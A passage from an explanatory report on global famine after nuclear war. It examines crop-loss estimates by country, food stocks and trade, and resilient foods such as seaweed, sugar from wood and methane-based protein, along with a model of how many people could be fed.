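The 150 Tg case has a similar problem, since it assumes 11 times as many city explosions as the committee did. If a large war produced 10 to 25 Tg, which much of the evidence on fires and smoke supports, the closest rows of the table are those for 16 and 27 Tg. Their tolls are still around a billion people. But they depend on a climate model that predicts far more cooling from these amounts of smoke than the Canadian model does, so the true toll might be much lower.

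### Which countries would go hungry?

The next table shows how the food available in each country changes in the second year, compared with 2010, when trade has stopped and people eat half of the animal feed.

| Country | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 37 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +71% | −1% | −60% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −41% | −75% | −99.6% |
| Russia | +25% | −56% | −88% | −99% |
| France | +59% | +33% | +16% | −99% |
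| India | −1% | 0% | −5% | −65% |

The United States starts with a large food surplus because it exports so much grain and feeds so much to animals. With 5 Tg of soot, Americans could have far more food than they eat now. With 16 Tg, they would still have about as much as in 2010. But they would have to change what they eat, because if farmers kept feeding animals as before, the United States would lose 46% of its food with 16 Tg.

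China has much less to spare. It would gain little by switching animal feed to people, and would lose about two-fifths of its food in the 16 Tg case. Russia would do even worse at that level because much of its farmland is far north. India is close to the equator and would hold up well unless the amount of soot were very large, provided the monsoon doesn't fail more badly than the model predicts.

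The group left out damage from the war itself, such as burned cities and contaminated fields, so its figures are too optimistic for countries under attack. But they are a reasonable guide for an AI leader that had shot down every incoming missile. An American government in that position could probably feed its people without any imports after 16 Tg of soot, if it could ration feed and move grain around the country. After 37 Tg, the country would have less than half the food it needed, and after 150 Tg almost none.

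Australia is the main exception in the 150 Tg case. Once trade stops, Australians get almost half of their calories from wheat, and in the model their wheat yields rise or drop only slightly, because much of the country is currently too hot for the crop. New Zealand also does better than most. In other modelling cited in the New Zealand study, the country's crop losses range from 8% to 61%, depending on the war.

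Australia's good result depends heavily on how one model simulates one crop. Parts of a large country can also run short of food even when the national average is adequate. Both countries would probably receive many refugees from Asia.

### Does the estimate hold up?

The assumption that trade stops accounts for much of the toll in the smaller cases. Even if every country had a normal harvest, the end of trade would leave 5.2% of the world's people, or about 350 million, without food by the study's method. The toll in the 5 Tg case is lower, at 255 million, only because that case assumes people also eat half of the animal feed. Those 255 million would therefore starve mostly because trade stops, with the cold adding somewhat to the number.

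The study also includes a scenario in which all countries share their food evenly. With 5 Tg of soot, everyone would have enough even if farmers kept all their animals and households wasted a fifth of their food. With 16 Tg, halving the waste would be enough to feed everyone, and with 27 Tg, eliminating it would be just enough. With 47 Tg, people would also have to eat all of the animal feed.

In the 150 Tg case, by contrast, the study's figures imply that the world would have about 530 kilocalories per person per day in the second year. Even with perfect distribution, that would provide a full ration to only 28% of people, so free trade would cut the toll only from 5.3 billion to about 4.8 billion. Almost all of the deaths would result from a global shortage of food, and trade could not prevent them unless people found other things to eat.

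#### How much could farmers adapt?

In the crop model, every crop stays where it grows today, and farmers cannot switch to hardier crops, plant new land or build greenhouses. Real farmers would try all of these, and some are quite simple. For example, they could replace grain with potatoes or beets, which tolerate cold and dim light better.

*Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimated that changing which crops grow where could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter, which would save a huge number of lives. But if only a tenth of the normal harvest is left, doubling it gives only a fifth of normal. Farmers would also need seed for the new crops within months, and would need to know which crops to plant before they had seen the new climate. Foods that need no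 farmland could reduce the death toll much further if countries could produce enough of them in time.

#### Would countries share what they had?

The study's rule for sharing food within a country is optimistic because it gives survivors exactly what they need and everyone else nothing. No government could ration food this way, and hardly any would want to. Some people would eat more than their ration, and others would get enough to survive for months but not for years, so more people would die than the formula implies. Even in 2020, when the world produced more than enough food for everyone, between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished.

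Two things suggest that fewer people would starve. A person can live for a while on less than 1,911 kilocalories a day, especially without physical work, although about 1,150 is too little even for a body at rest. The study also keeps the population constant after the explosions and the first year of hunger, so it counts people who have already died when it divides up the food. If the war killed 360 million people at once, the survivors would have somewhat more to eat.

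#### What does the crop model miss?

The Rutgers group ran each case above 5 Tg only once, with one climate model and one crop model. In the 5 Tg case, where a comparison is possible, its crop model gave losses of about 7%, compared with an average of 11% across the six models that Jägermeyr and colleagues used.

The crop model also leaves out several causes of damage, including sudden killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light, and the loss of pollinating insects. It assumes that irrigated fields always get enough water, which seems unlikely after a 150 Tg war that cut rainfall in half. All of these simplifications make the model underestimate losses.

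Wheat losses are harder to judge. The group simulated only spring wheat and assumed that winter wheat would lose the same share. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, argue that the group may have underestimated wheat yields, because farmers could switch to winter wheat, which is hardier. But in the six-model comparison, winter wheat lost 13% and spring wheat only 7%, because winter wheat is in the ground during the coldest months. Switching might help where winters are mild, but based on these models there is little reason to expect it to help further north.

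The most basic problem is that researchers built and tested these models for today's light levels and a stable or warming climate. Nobody had checked whether they worked in the cold and dim light of a nuclear winter.

### The first growth-chamber trial

Blouin, Abrams and colleagues published the first direct test, *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, in May 2026. They grew wheat, potatoes and canola (an oilseed) in sealed growth chambers, with light and temperature set to match an extreme nuclear winter at a tropical site and a temperate one.

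The tropical chamber stayed at 18 to 20 °C, with about a tenth of the light of full midday sun. Wheat produced 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average, and the underwatered pots did about as well as the others. Canola and potato yields seemed comparable to world averages, although the team had only one pot of each.

In the temperate chamber, the wheat fell over because its stems were too weak, a problem farmers call lodging. The team could still recover 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes of grain per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would leave much of a flattened crop on the ground. Wheat in a similar chamber with more light stayed upright, so the dim light probably caused the lodging. Canola stayed upright and yielded about the same in both chambers.

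Existing crop models do not include this kind of collapse. The omission hardly matters for the United States, Russia and China after a 150 Tg war, because the Rutgers model already puts their harvests close to zero. It could matter much more for Australia, which depends on wheat in the model and would also get less light than normal. If Australian wheat fell over too, Australia might lose much of its advantage as the best-placed large country in the study.

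The tropical results are more encouraging than the famine estimates. They support the idea that warm countries could replace tropical crops damaged by the cold with wheat and potatoes. But the wheat result comes from only six indoor pots, with no storms or pests, and the trial did not include rice or maize. Jehn's overview suggests small field trials as the next step.

### Stocks, trade and prices

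How quickly a food shortage becomes a famine depends on how much food is stored. Jägermeyr and colleagues found that the world's maize and wheat reserves in 2006 to 2008 equaled 20% of a year's use, or 2.4 months. Jehn's overview cites a higher estimate, about three-quarters of a year, for all stored food.

Reserves of 20% would cover an 11% shortfall for almost two years. Even reserves at the higher estimate would cover a 90% shortfall for only about ten months. After a large war, stocks would therefore run out before the coldest years unless governments rationed food from the start.

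Jägermeyr and colleagues modeled how the shortage would spread through the maize and wheat trade after a 5 Tg war. In their model, a country whose harvest falls first uses its reserves and buys more from abroad, and only then cuts its own consumption and exports. In the first year, world reserves dropped from 20% to 11% of annual use, but world consumption of the two grains fell by only 1%. By the fourth year, 132 of 153 countries had no reserves left, and world consumption had fallen by 13%.

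Poor importing countries suffered most, even though their own harvests often did fairly well. Somalia lost 92% of its wheat supply and Niger 63%. Altogether, 1.3 billion people lived in countries that lost more than a fifth of their maize and wheat. The United States, Brazil and Argentina lost less than 3%, because they could keep grain they would normally have exported. So a country with a large export surplus could keep its food supply almost intact in a small war by passing the shortage on to its customers.

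Jehn and colleagues looked at trade after larger wars, using the harvest losses from the 2022 famine study. They deliberately kept their model simple by assuming that if a country's yield drops by 30%, for example, all of its exports also drop by 30%, and that nobody finds new suppliers.

With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lost between half and all of their wheat imports. The big northern exporters (the United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine) had little left to sell, and Australia became the last major wheat exporter. If it also stopped selling, the world wheat trade would almost end. Rice imports fell less, by 30 to 50% in most countries, because India, the largest exporter, stays relatively warm. Almost every country in the Northern Hemisphere lost most or all of its imported maize. Removing the United States and Russia from the trade network, as if the war had destroyed them, made little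 further difference to wheat imports.

Even with 16 Tg, many countries lost between 40% and almost all of their imports of the four crops. These figures probably understate how much trade would shrink, because a country that normally exports 30% of its harvest would have nothing left to sell if it lost 30% of that harvest and fed its own people first. Jehn and colleagues describe their results as the minimum disruption to expect from lower yields alone.

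Governments have restricted food exports in much smaller crises. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other rice exporters limited sales to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled within months, although the world's rice harvest had not failed. Jehn's overview cites this crisis as a small-scale example of how trade bans could spread after a nuclear war. It is a good reason to take the famine study's assumption of no trade seriously, but the 2008 bans were partial and temporary, so they don't show that trade would stop completely.

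Higher prices would also lead farmers to plant more land and traders to hold back stocks for later. People who could no longer afford meat would leave more grain for others. In 2022, economists and climate scientists included such responses in models of the world economy after a 5 Tg war. They argued that farmers' decisions and trade would change how much food was available and where famine struck. They also suggested that even a small war could cause a large jump in food prices.

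*Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) modelled the production, consumption and storage of cereals through several bad years. It found that price incentives would make the loss of food smaller than earlier studies had estimated. But prices rose steeply in every scenario, and to more than ten times today's level in several. Most people in rich countries could still buy bread at that price, since grain is a small part of what they spend, but hundreds of millions of poorer people could not. Markets might therefore reduce the total shortage while still leaving many people to starve because they couldn't afford food.

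The results also depended on how well people predicted how long and severe the crisis would be. Overestimating it did some harm because people would hold back food that others needed, but underestimating it was worse because they would eat too much of their reserves early on. A government would have to decide how strictly to ration food before it knew how bad the next harvest would be.

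## What food can be produced with little sun and warmth?

Even in a severe nuclear winter, people could get food from cold-tolerant crops near the equator, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and bacteria that live on natural gas. In theory, simple greenhouses and sugar from wood could each supply almost a third of the world's calories within about a year. Nobody has tried to expand production of any of these foods that fast.

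Two engineers, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, started this field with their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. They argued that storing several years of food for everyone would cost far too much, and that learning to produce food quickly without much sun would be cheaper. Denkenberger works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that has done much of the research since.

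The most complete guide to the field is the review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, by García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025). They define a resilient food as one that can feed a large share of the world, can still be produced during a catastrophe, and can be scaled up before stored food runs out. They expect stored food to last about six months. The table gives the main estimates for a severe nuclear winter.

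| Food | How much, and how soon | Cost of a day's calories | Produced on a large scale today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops now used for feed and fuel | up to 70% more food from the same harvest, almost at once | about the same as other crops | yes |
| Relocated crops | about double the remaining harvest, from the next planting | no estimate | yes |
| Tropical greenhouses | 30% of world calories after a year | about $1.40 more than normal | yes, but on a tiny share of farmland |
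| Seaweed | equal to 45% of world calories within a year, only partly as food | $0.45 to $0.90 before retail costs | yes, mostly in Asia |
| Sugar from wood | 28% after nine months | $0.43 | no |
| Protein from natural gas | 2% after a year, about a quarter after three and a half | $1.20 to $2.80 | only starting, mainly as animal feed |
| Protein from hydrogen | all of the world's protein within six years | no estimate | no |
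| Synthetic fat | all of the world's fat within one to two years | $0.74 to $2.71 | no |

### Crops that now go to animals and fuel

The quickest measure is for people to eat the crops that now go to animal feed, biofuel and other uses. Farm animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops and 53% of the protein, and another 9% of the calories goes to biofuel and other uses. A chicken yields about one calorie for every eight it eats, and cattle yield less than one for every 30. Eating all of these crops directly would provide about 70% more food from the same harvest, enough for another 4 billion people.

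The maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022, about 5.2 billion bushels, contained enough calories for 600 million people. Biofuels provide only about 5% as much energy there as petroleum fuels, so the country would give up little fuel by using the maize as food. Laws that require fuel companies to use a fixed amount of biofuel could hinder this, because they apply even after a bad harvest. Governments could amend these laws in advance to suspend the requirement whenever food prices rise very high.

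Farmers could not slaughter all their animals at once, because slaughterhouses and cold stores have limited capacity. It would be easier to stop breeding pigs and chickens immediately and move cattle onto grass and straw, which people can't digest. By one estimate, milk from grass-fed cows could provide 8.5% of the world's calories. But most dairy cows are breeds that normally eat a lot of grain, and nobody knows how much milk they would give on straw.

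Giving people the crops now used for meat and fuel only makes the remaining harvest feed more people, so it helps little in the largest soot cases, except in a few big exporters. Argentina's crops contain enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its population. After a war that produced 150 Tg of soot, Argentina could feed almost four times its population if it stopped using crops for meat and fuel, but it could not feed even its own people if it continued.

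### Moving crops towards the equator

Farmers could also change what they grow. Blouin and colleagues simulated six crops in three cases. Without any changes, world crop calories fell by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. Relocating crops could roughly double output in the worst years of a severe winter, but it would not prevent widespread famine in the severe cases.

The best crops depend on how cold it gets. In a mild nuclear winter, farmers would do best by growing more rice and maize, which produce a lot of calories but need warmth. In a severe one, they would have to switch large areas to crops that tolerate cold, such as rapeseed.

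Potatoes, rapeseed and some beans grow at temperatures between 0 and 15 °C, while wheat, barley and sugar beet can also survive frost. Large parts of the tropics would probably stay frost-free during the growing season even with 150 Tg of soot. In the growth-chamber trial described in the last section, canola, a type of rapeseed, stayed upright in dim light that made wheat collapse.

Seed could be the hardest thing to find. Most seed for cold-tolerant crops is in northern countries, while the land that could still grow them is mostly in the tropics. To plant enough, farmers might have to use grain that people need to eat. The crops would also be unfamiliar to them. Turchin and Denkenberger (2025), in *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions*, suggest teaching tropical farmers how northern farmers protect plants from frost.

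Saving seed from last year's local crop may not work well. McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that many traditional cereal varieties, which farmers have adapted to local conditions over generations, would no longer suit the climate where they grow (*Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe*).

Countries could also plant more land. The United States pays farmers to keep about 9 million hectares (22 million acres) out of production for conservation, and they could plant much of it at short notice. Cotton takes up another 33 million hectares worldwide. One study estimates that the world could double its cropland in less than a year by clearing young forest on gentle slopes, but this would require far more forestry and earth-moving machinery than most tropical countries have. Much of that machinery is in northern countries that could no longer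 use it on their own fields.

### Greenhouses

A simple greenhouse, made of plastic sheeting over a wooden frame, lets in sunlight and traps heat, so crops that need warmth could keep growing in a tropical region that had become too cool for them. Alvarado and colleagues estimated in 2020 that such greenhouses could provide about 30% of the world's food after the first year and would add about $2.30 to the price of a kilogram of food. If this means a kilogram of dry grain, they would add about $1.40 to the cost of a person's daily calories.

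Greenhouses are a mature technology, but today they cover only about 1.3 million hectares, less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. If a hectare under plastic produced 5 tonnes of grain a year, growing 30% of the world's food would take about 100 million hectares, almost 80 times the present area. Factories would struggle to make enough plastic film.

It is also unclear how well crops would grow inside greenhouses. The plastic blocks some light, which would already be scarce after a very large war. Simple frames could collapse in a storm or under snow, and in some places the greenhouses might need heating. They therefore look most useful where the sky is still fairly bright and the main problem is cold.

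### Seaweed

Seaweed farmers tie small pieces of seaweed to ropes that hang from buoys, then harvest them once they have grown. This takes a lot of labour but little skill or equipment. Farmers harvested 35 million tonnes (wet weight) in 2019, mostly in East and Southeast Asia.

In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled seaweed growth after a 150 Tg war. They estimated that within a year the world could produce seaweed equal to 45% of its calorie needs. Surface cooling can bring up nutrients from deeper water, which partly makes up for the lost light. In a cost study cited in the review by García Martínez and colleagues, Michael Hinge's team found that the world could produce about 250 million tonnes of dry seaweed a year for $0.50 per kilogram or less, and 750 million tonnes for $1 or less. The smaller amount would cover about 10% of people's calories. Indonesia, Nigeria and India have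 the most potential for cheap production.

Seaweed grows fast enough to supply 45% of world calories. If nine-tenths of today's harvest is water, that would take about 300 times as much seaweed as is grown now. At 10% a day, well below the best rate in Jehn's model, seaweed would multiply 300-fold in two months. The limits are rope, boats, workers and drying. Drying accounts for about half of the cost, and it would be harder under a dark sky because farmers could not leave the harvest in the sun.

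People can eat only so much seaweed because it contains a lot of iodine and other minerals, though processing can remove much of the iodine. Many people outside East Asia also lack the gut bacteria that help digest it. Animals could eat some of the rest, but they would turn only a small part of it into human food. Seaweed is still one of the better proposals, because farmers already grow it on a large scale and growing it requires little industry.

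### Sugar from wood and straw

Wood and straw are largely cellulose, which is made of sugar molecules joined in long chains that people can't digest. A factory can release the sugar by softening the material and then adding enzymes that cut the chains. It then filters out the solids and concentrates the syrup.

Paper mills already carry out some of the steps in making sugar from wood. They chop and cook wood, and they have boilers and wastewater plants. Throup, García Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries*, compared a typical mill with an American government design for a sugar plant and found that the mill already had 85% of the equipment by cost. The main missing parts were tanks for the enzyme step and equipment to make the enzymes.

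Once converted, an average mill would produce about 110,000 tonnes of digestible sugar a year. The world has about 4,260 mills of this size, so together they would produce roughly 470 million tonnes. Supplying everyone's calories for a year would take about 1,700 million tonnes of sugar, which gives the estimate of 28%. Converting each mill would cost $57 million, or around $240 billion in total.

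The schedule assumes crews work around the clock, which cuts construction time to 32% of normal and raises labour costs by about half. The mills would start at half capacity after four weeks of planning and 19 weeks of building, and reach full output about nine months after the war.

Throup and colleagues defend this pace with an example from the Second World War. In October 1940 the American government asked car makers to build aircraft parts they had never made, and by the following March one division of General Motors was making 350 aircraft engines a month. However, the division's factories were undamaged and its workers had enough to eat.

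The study leaves out getting wood to the mills. Each kilogram of sugar takes about 2.7 kg of dry wood, so the mills would need around 1.3 billion tonnes a year. Straw could replace some of the wood, but a nuclear winter would leave much less straw too. The study also assumes that having fewer people to feed would offset the war's damage to factories, which could be badly wrong for any one country. It also extrapolates the number of mills from the number in Europe.

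The sugar might also be unsafe. The process can create furfural, a toxic chemical that the factory has to remove, and nobody has done full safety tests on sugar from a converted paper mill. When the US Department of Energy asked about the technology in 2016, 11 companies or institutions could make sugar from plant fibre by the tonne each day, but only one described its sugar as edible. Two other companies, Renmatix and Comet Bio, have since developed edible versions.

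Sugar should also provide no more than about a quarter of a person's calories, according to the US Institute of Medicine. The converted mills would already supply that much, so building more plants would do little for human diets.

Two other foods could come from plants that people don't normally eat. Mushrooms grow on wood in the dark, but they are mostly water and take a lot of labour. They provide about 0.2% of the world's calories today and would be more useful for vitamins than for calories. Leaf protein looks more promising. A factory presses the juice out of leaves, heats it until the protein clumps together, then separates and dries the protein. In *Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar*, Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2026) modelled factories that make both protein and sugar from crops such as alfalfa and clover. They estimated that these factories,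 if built quickly, could meet the world's protein needs in one to two years, at $1 to $2 per person per day. Most wild leaves could not replace these crops. One early test found at least eight toxic chemicals in red maple leaves.

### Protein from natural gas

Some bacteria live on methane, the main part of natural gas. A factory grows them in tanks of water and feeds them methane, oxygen, ammonia and a few minerals. It then separates out the cells and dries them into a powder that is roughly two-thirds protein. Food of this kind is called single-cell protein.

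García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, estimated how much energy goes into one kilogram of powder:

| Use | Energy (kilowatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Natural gas for the bacteria (2.2 to 2.7 cubic metres) | 21.2 to 32.5 |
| Running the tanks | 1.6 |
| Separating the cells from the water | 0.8 |
| Drying | 5.8 |
| Taking oxygen from the air | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Total | 31.0 to 42.5 |

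A kilogram of powder contains 6.1 kilowatt-hours of food energy (about 5,250 kilocalories), enough to feed one person for two and a half days. This food energy is 15 to 20% of the energy used to make the powder.

A plant that makes 100,800 tonnes a year would normally cost $329 million and take 87 weeks to build. With crews working around the clock, it would cost $481 million and take 27 weeks. The study assumes that the world could spend $489 billion a year on these plants, which is what the chemical, power, paper and similar industries normally invest. That would pay for about 1,020 plants a year, or about 530 in each 27-week round of building.

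Once they are running fully, 530 plants would provide about 4% of the world's calories. But new plants run at half capacity for about five months while engineers fix problems. With four weeks of planning first, the first round would still be at half capacity after a year. Continuing in the same way gives these totals:

| Time after the war | World calories | World protein needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 9% |
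| 2 years | 10% | 45% |
| 3 years | 19% | 80% |
| 4 years | 27% | more than 100% |

The study's best estimate is that meeting all protein needs would take three and a half years, with a range of two and a half to four and a half. Most people would run out of stored food long before then. Factories built before a war would help far more, since each could provide protein for up to 2.6 million people from the start.

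In a 2015 paper, Denkenberger and Pearce suggested that methane protein could supply all of the world's calories in about six months. They based this on how fast production might grow, while the newer estimate is based on how fast people can build factories. If the whole construction industry, which spends about $12 trillion a year, could switch to building these factories, they might supply all calories in just over a year. Such a switch seems very unlikely, because workers who build roads and houses can't easily start making specialised tanks and centrifuges.

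Gas supply is much less of a problem. Meeting all protein needs would take 12 to 25% of the natural gas the world produces. Oil companies burn off, release or pump back underground enough gas to cover at least half of this need, though much of it is far from where people live. The factories would also use 5 to 8% of the world's electricity and about a quarter of its ammonia, which farmers would need less of if they planted fewer fields.

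People could not safely eat much of the powder untreated. It contains 8 to 12% nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), which can cause gout and kidney stones in large amounts. An adult would reach the daily safety limit of 4 grams of nucleic acids after eating about 44 grams of powder. Heat treatment can reduce the nucleic acids to about 2%, which would let an adult safely eat 200 grams of powder a day, or half a day's calories. The same treatment already works for Quorn, a protein food made from fungus.

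The industry is still small. In 2022 a typical commercial plant made 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, and no data existed from a plant as large as the study's design. Companies such as Calysta and Unibio have focused on animal feed. ALLFED's *High tech solutions* says that methane protein is not yet on track for approval as human food. A government could waive the usual approval in a famine, but it would still need to know that people could safely eat the powder for years.

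### Protein from hydrogen

Other bacteria can live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Factories can make the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, so a country could produce protein this way without natural gas. *Potential of Microbial Protein from Hydrogen for Preventing Mass Starvation* (García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues, 2020) estimated that this could meet the world's protein needs within six years. It would take longer than using methane because the world would also have to build the equipment to make hydrogen.

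Electricity is the biggest cost. *Power to food*, a preprint that compares ways of turning electricity into food, puts the efficiency of hydrogen bacteria at 10% or more. A day's food contains about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, so producing it at 10% efficiency would take 24 kilowatt-hours per person. Feeding everyone this way would take about three times as much electricity as the world uses, and providing only protein would take about 70% as much as the world uses.

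Growing crops under lamps would cost hundreds of dollars for one person's daily calories, according to the review by García Martínez and colleagues. Even microalgae, the most efficient option under artificial light, turn only about 2% of the electricity into food energy.

Solar panels could power some of this production. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, a study from outside ALLFED, found that solar-powered microbes produce more calories and protein per hectare than staple crops at every light level it considered. Higher yields per hectare don't show that these systems could be built quickly, however, and a severe nuclear winter could cut the world's wind and solar power by up to 59%.

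Hydrogen is also explosive and dissolves poorly in water, which makes it hard to get enough to the bacteria. Wageningen University & Research's *Hydrogen gas fermentation as the future protein source* lists gas transfer, safety, energy use and scale as the main obstacles. Hydrogen protein is closer to approval as human food than methane protein, but it is better suited to a country with a lot of spare electricity than to a sudden worldwide famine.

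### Synthetic fat

Chemists can also make edible fat from paraffin wax, which comes from oil. They react the wax with oxygen to make fatty acids, then combine these with glycerol, as in ordinary fat. Germany used this process to make fat for human consumption during the Second World War, with wax made from coal.

*Synthetic Fat From Petroleum as a Resilient Food for Global Catastrophes* (García Martínez, Alvarado and Denkenberger, 2021) estimated that if factories were built around the clock, they could meet the world's fat needs in one to two years. Fat made from the available paraffin could provide 8 to 17% of the world's calories. Fat has more than twice as many calories per gram as sugar or protein, so it is cheap to transport. But no industry makes this food today, so the first factories would probably run into problems that the estimate does not include.

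### Could people live on these foods?

A diet of sugar, seaweed and bacterial powder could be adequate, though it would be unpleasant, and too much of any one of them would be unhealthy. Pham and colleagues concluded in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) that combinations of resilient foods could meet the dietary guidelines needed to keep people alive.

Vitamins are probably easier to supply than calories. Factories already make 140,000 tonnes of vitamin C a year, and mushrooms treated with ultraviolet light can provide vitamin D. Bacterial protein contains several B vitamins, including B12. Fish and shellfish could supply omega-3 fats, though mussels and similar shellfish would be an expensive source of calories, at $2.50 to $10 per person per day.

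The bigger risk is that some of the foods would not be available, because a war that destroyed power grids and factories would rule out most of the industrial ones. Farmers could still grow potatoes and keep cattle on grass, and coastal communities could still grow seaweed if they had rope. A country that kept its industry would have many more options.

### How reliable are the estimates?

ALLFED staff or close collaborators wrote most of the studies in this section. Three of the 2025 review's four authors have ties to ALLFED, which also helped fund it, and much of the review covers their earlier work. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Eating Trees May Not Be Only for Beavers*, ALLFED and the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for the sugar study. People who have spent years promoting resilient foods may be inclined to choose optimistic assumptions.

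The group has sharply cut its own early estimates, which is some evidence against a simple bias. In 2014 Denkenberger and Pearce thought that sugar from plant fibre could supply all the world's calories after a year. In the later study, the group called this optimistic and reduced it to 28% after nine months. The estimate for methane protein fell even further. Critics could reasonably add that more detailed work may lower the numbers again.

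Researchers outside ALLFED have checked parts of its case. The Rutgers famine study included the switch from animal feed to human food. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* found that faster-ripening maize gave a benefit of about 10%, which is useful but much smaller than the doubling ALLFED expects from changing both crops and locations. A group in New Zealand found that the country could feed itself on frost-resistant crops if it planted more of them. There seems to be much less outside work on how fast anyone could build the factories, which matters most for the industrial foods.

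The construction times in the methane study come from a small set of British factories, corrected for working around the clock. The sugar study used the same method, so a single mistake could affect the estimates for several foods. Converting one real paper mill as fast as possible would be more informative than another model. The review recommends such trials for sugar and methane protein.

The industrial estimates also shouldn't be added together, because the sugar and methane studies each assume that their food gets the entire $489 billion a year and the same welders, engineers and equipment makers. Converting all the paper mills would use about half of the first year's money, leaving enough for only about half as many methane plants.

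## Could that food be produced and shared in time?

According to the most detailed model of the problem, the world could in principle feed everyone even after a war that put 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, if countries rationed stored food, expanded resilient foods at full speed and kept trading food. If food trade stopped, about a third of the world's people would go without food. The model leaves out bombed factories, power cuts and frozen water mains, so the real outcome would probably be worse.

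### Stores run out before new food arrives

Estimates of how long the world's stored food would last range from about six months to a year. The coldest weather would come in the second and third years, and the worst harvests in the third and fourth. Production of most resilient foods would start from almost nothing and take many months to build up. Countries would therefore have to start saving food and building factories in the first few weeks, while the shops were still full.

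Rationing stored food from the start makes a large difference. Suppose a country has 12 months of food in store, and its harvests cover 30% of its needs for the next four years. If everyone eats normally, the stores cover the other 70% for about 17 months, and then the food supply drops to 30% of needs for the remaining 31 months. If the government spreads the stores evenly over the four years, they add 25% of needs each month, and the supply stays at 55%.

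Some countries would run short of food before new sources could help. Nigeria harvests late in the year and stores little, so without imports it could run out within six months of a war in May.

### How the model works

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled food supplies month by month for ten years after a 150 Tg war. They used linear optimisation, a mathematical method for finding the best plan when every limit is a simple sum or proportion. Their plan makes the worst month as good as possible. It maximises:

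the smallest value, over 120 months, of (calories people eat ÷ calories people need)

The study assumes that each person needs 2,100 kilocalories per day. If the food available in the worst month meets 60% of the population's need, the study counts 60% of people as fed and assumes that everyone else gets nothing. When several plans do equally well in the worst month, the model selects first for the greatest reliance on ordinary crops and stored food, and then for the steadiest supply.

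The main limits on the plan are:

- People can eat only what the world has produced or stored. The stores hold 12 months of food at the start of May, when the war begins.
- Without rationing, people use up the stores in the first 12 months.
- Seaweed can make up at most 10% of the diet.
- Work on seaweed farms starts after one month, and work on greenhouses and food factories after two. Switching crops improves harvests only after ten months.

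The resilient foods in the model are relocated crops, greenhouses, seaweed, methane protein and sugar made from wood. Two-thirds of the world's paper mills switch to making sugar, and the remaining industrial capacity goes into methane protein plants until month 33. Greenhouses cover 190 million hectares, almost 150 times today's area, and raise yields there by 44%. Relocation lifts the harvest in the coldest year from 11% to 17% of normal, a smaller gain than the doubling in the newer relocation study.

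The team simulated a world without food trade by running the model separately for each country and averaging the results, weighted by population. They simulated a world with trade by running it once, treating the whole planet as a single country.

### How many people could eat?

Each row of the table adds one measure to those above it.

| Measure | Fed without food trade | Fed with food trade |
|---|---|---|
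| None | 15% | no figure |
| Waste less, stop making biofuel from crops after 6 months and feeding them to animals after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Ration stored food | 37% | no figure |
| Feed people before animals and biofuel plants from the start | 51% | 69% |
| Add resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Trade saves the most people. It raises the share of people saved by 18 to 41 percentage points, depending on what else countries do. Without trade, resilient foods add 17 points, compared with 36 from wasting less, rationing and feeding people first. With trade, resilient foods add 40 points, because a country that makes more than it needs can sell the rest. About 17 of those 40 points come from relocated crops.

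The measures also depend on each other. Without rationing, resilient foods would add only 11 percentage points in a world without trade, since many people would have no food while the factories were being built. If countries kept the food reserve they normally carry over each year, rationing would feed only 28% of people instead of 37%.

The 2020 population was about 7.7 billion, so feeding 68% of people would leave about 2.5 billion without food. The 109% figure is close to the 116% that the model gives for an ordinary year, but if total supply were 9% lower than planned, some people would go without food.

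### Why do the famine estimates look so much worse?

The 2022 famine study found that more than 5 billion people could starve after the same war. Rivers and colleagues used that study's estimates of harvest losses, and they get similar results when they make similar assumptions. With no trade and no adaptation, 19% of people could be fed according to the famine study's method and 15% according to the newer model. The gap shrank when Rivers's team matched the earlier assumptions more closely.

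Nearly all of the gap between 15% and 109% therefore comes from what people do after the war. The famine study assumed no food trade, no stored food after the first year, and no new crops or foods. Allowing trade alone would save few people because there would be so little food to share, but trade becomes much more valuable once there is more food.

Neither result is a forecast. Rivers and colleagues call their result a best case and say its percentages are an upper bound on the share of people who would survive the famine, especially without trade. Eleven of the 12 authors work with ALLFED, which also funded the study.

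The method is optimistic in two ways. First, the model plans all ten years at once, with the harvests already known. A real government would have to guess future harvests, and Hinge and colleagues found that guessing wrong in either direction makes a food shock worse. Second, when there isn't enough food for everyone, the model's best plan holds some back for later years, which, taken literally, means giving nothing to part of the population while the warehouses are still full. A government would be much more likely to feed everyone at first and run out sooner.

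### Could poor countries afford the food?

The model with trade assumes that food is shared according to need, but in a market it goes to people who can pay for it. Asal, García Martínez and colleagues examined this problem in a 2025 preprint that has the same main title, *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, as the 2022 study by Pham's group. The 2022 study had examined whether resilient foods could make up an adequate diet, and Asal's group asked whether people in low-income countries could buy one for less than $1 a day.

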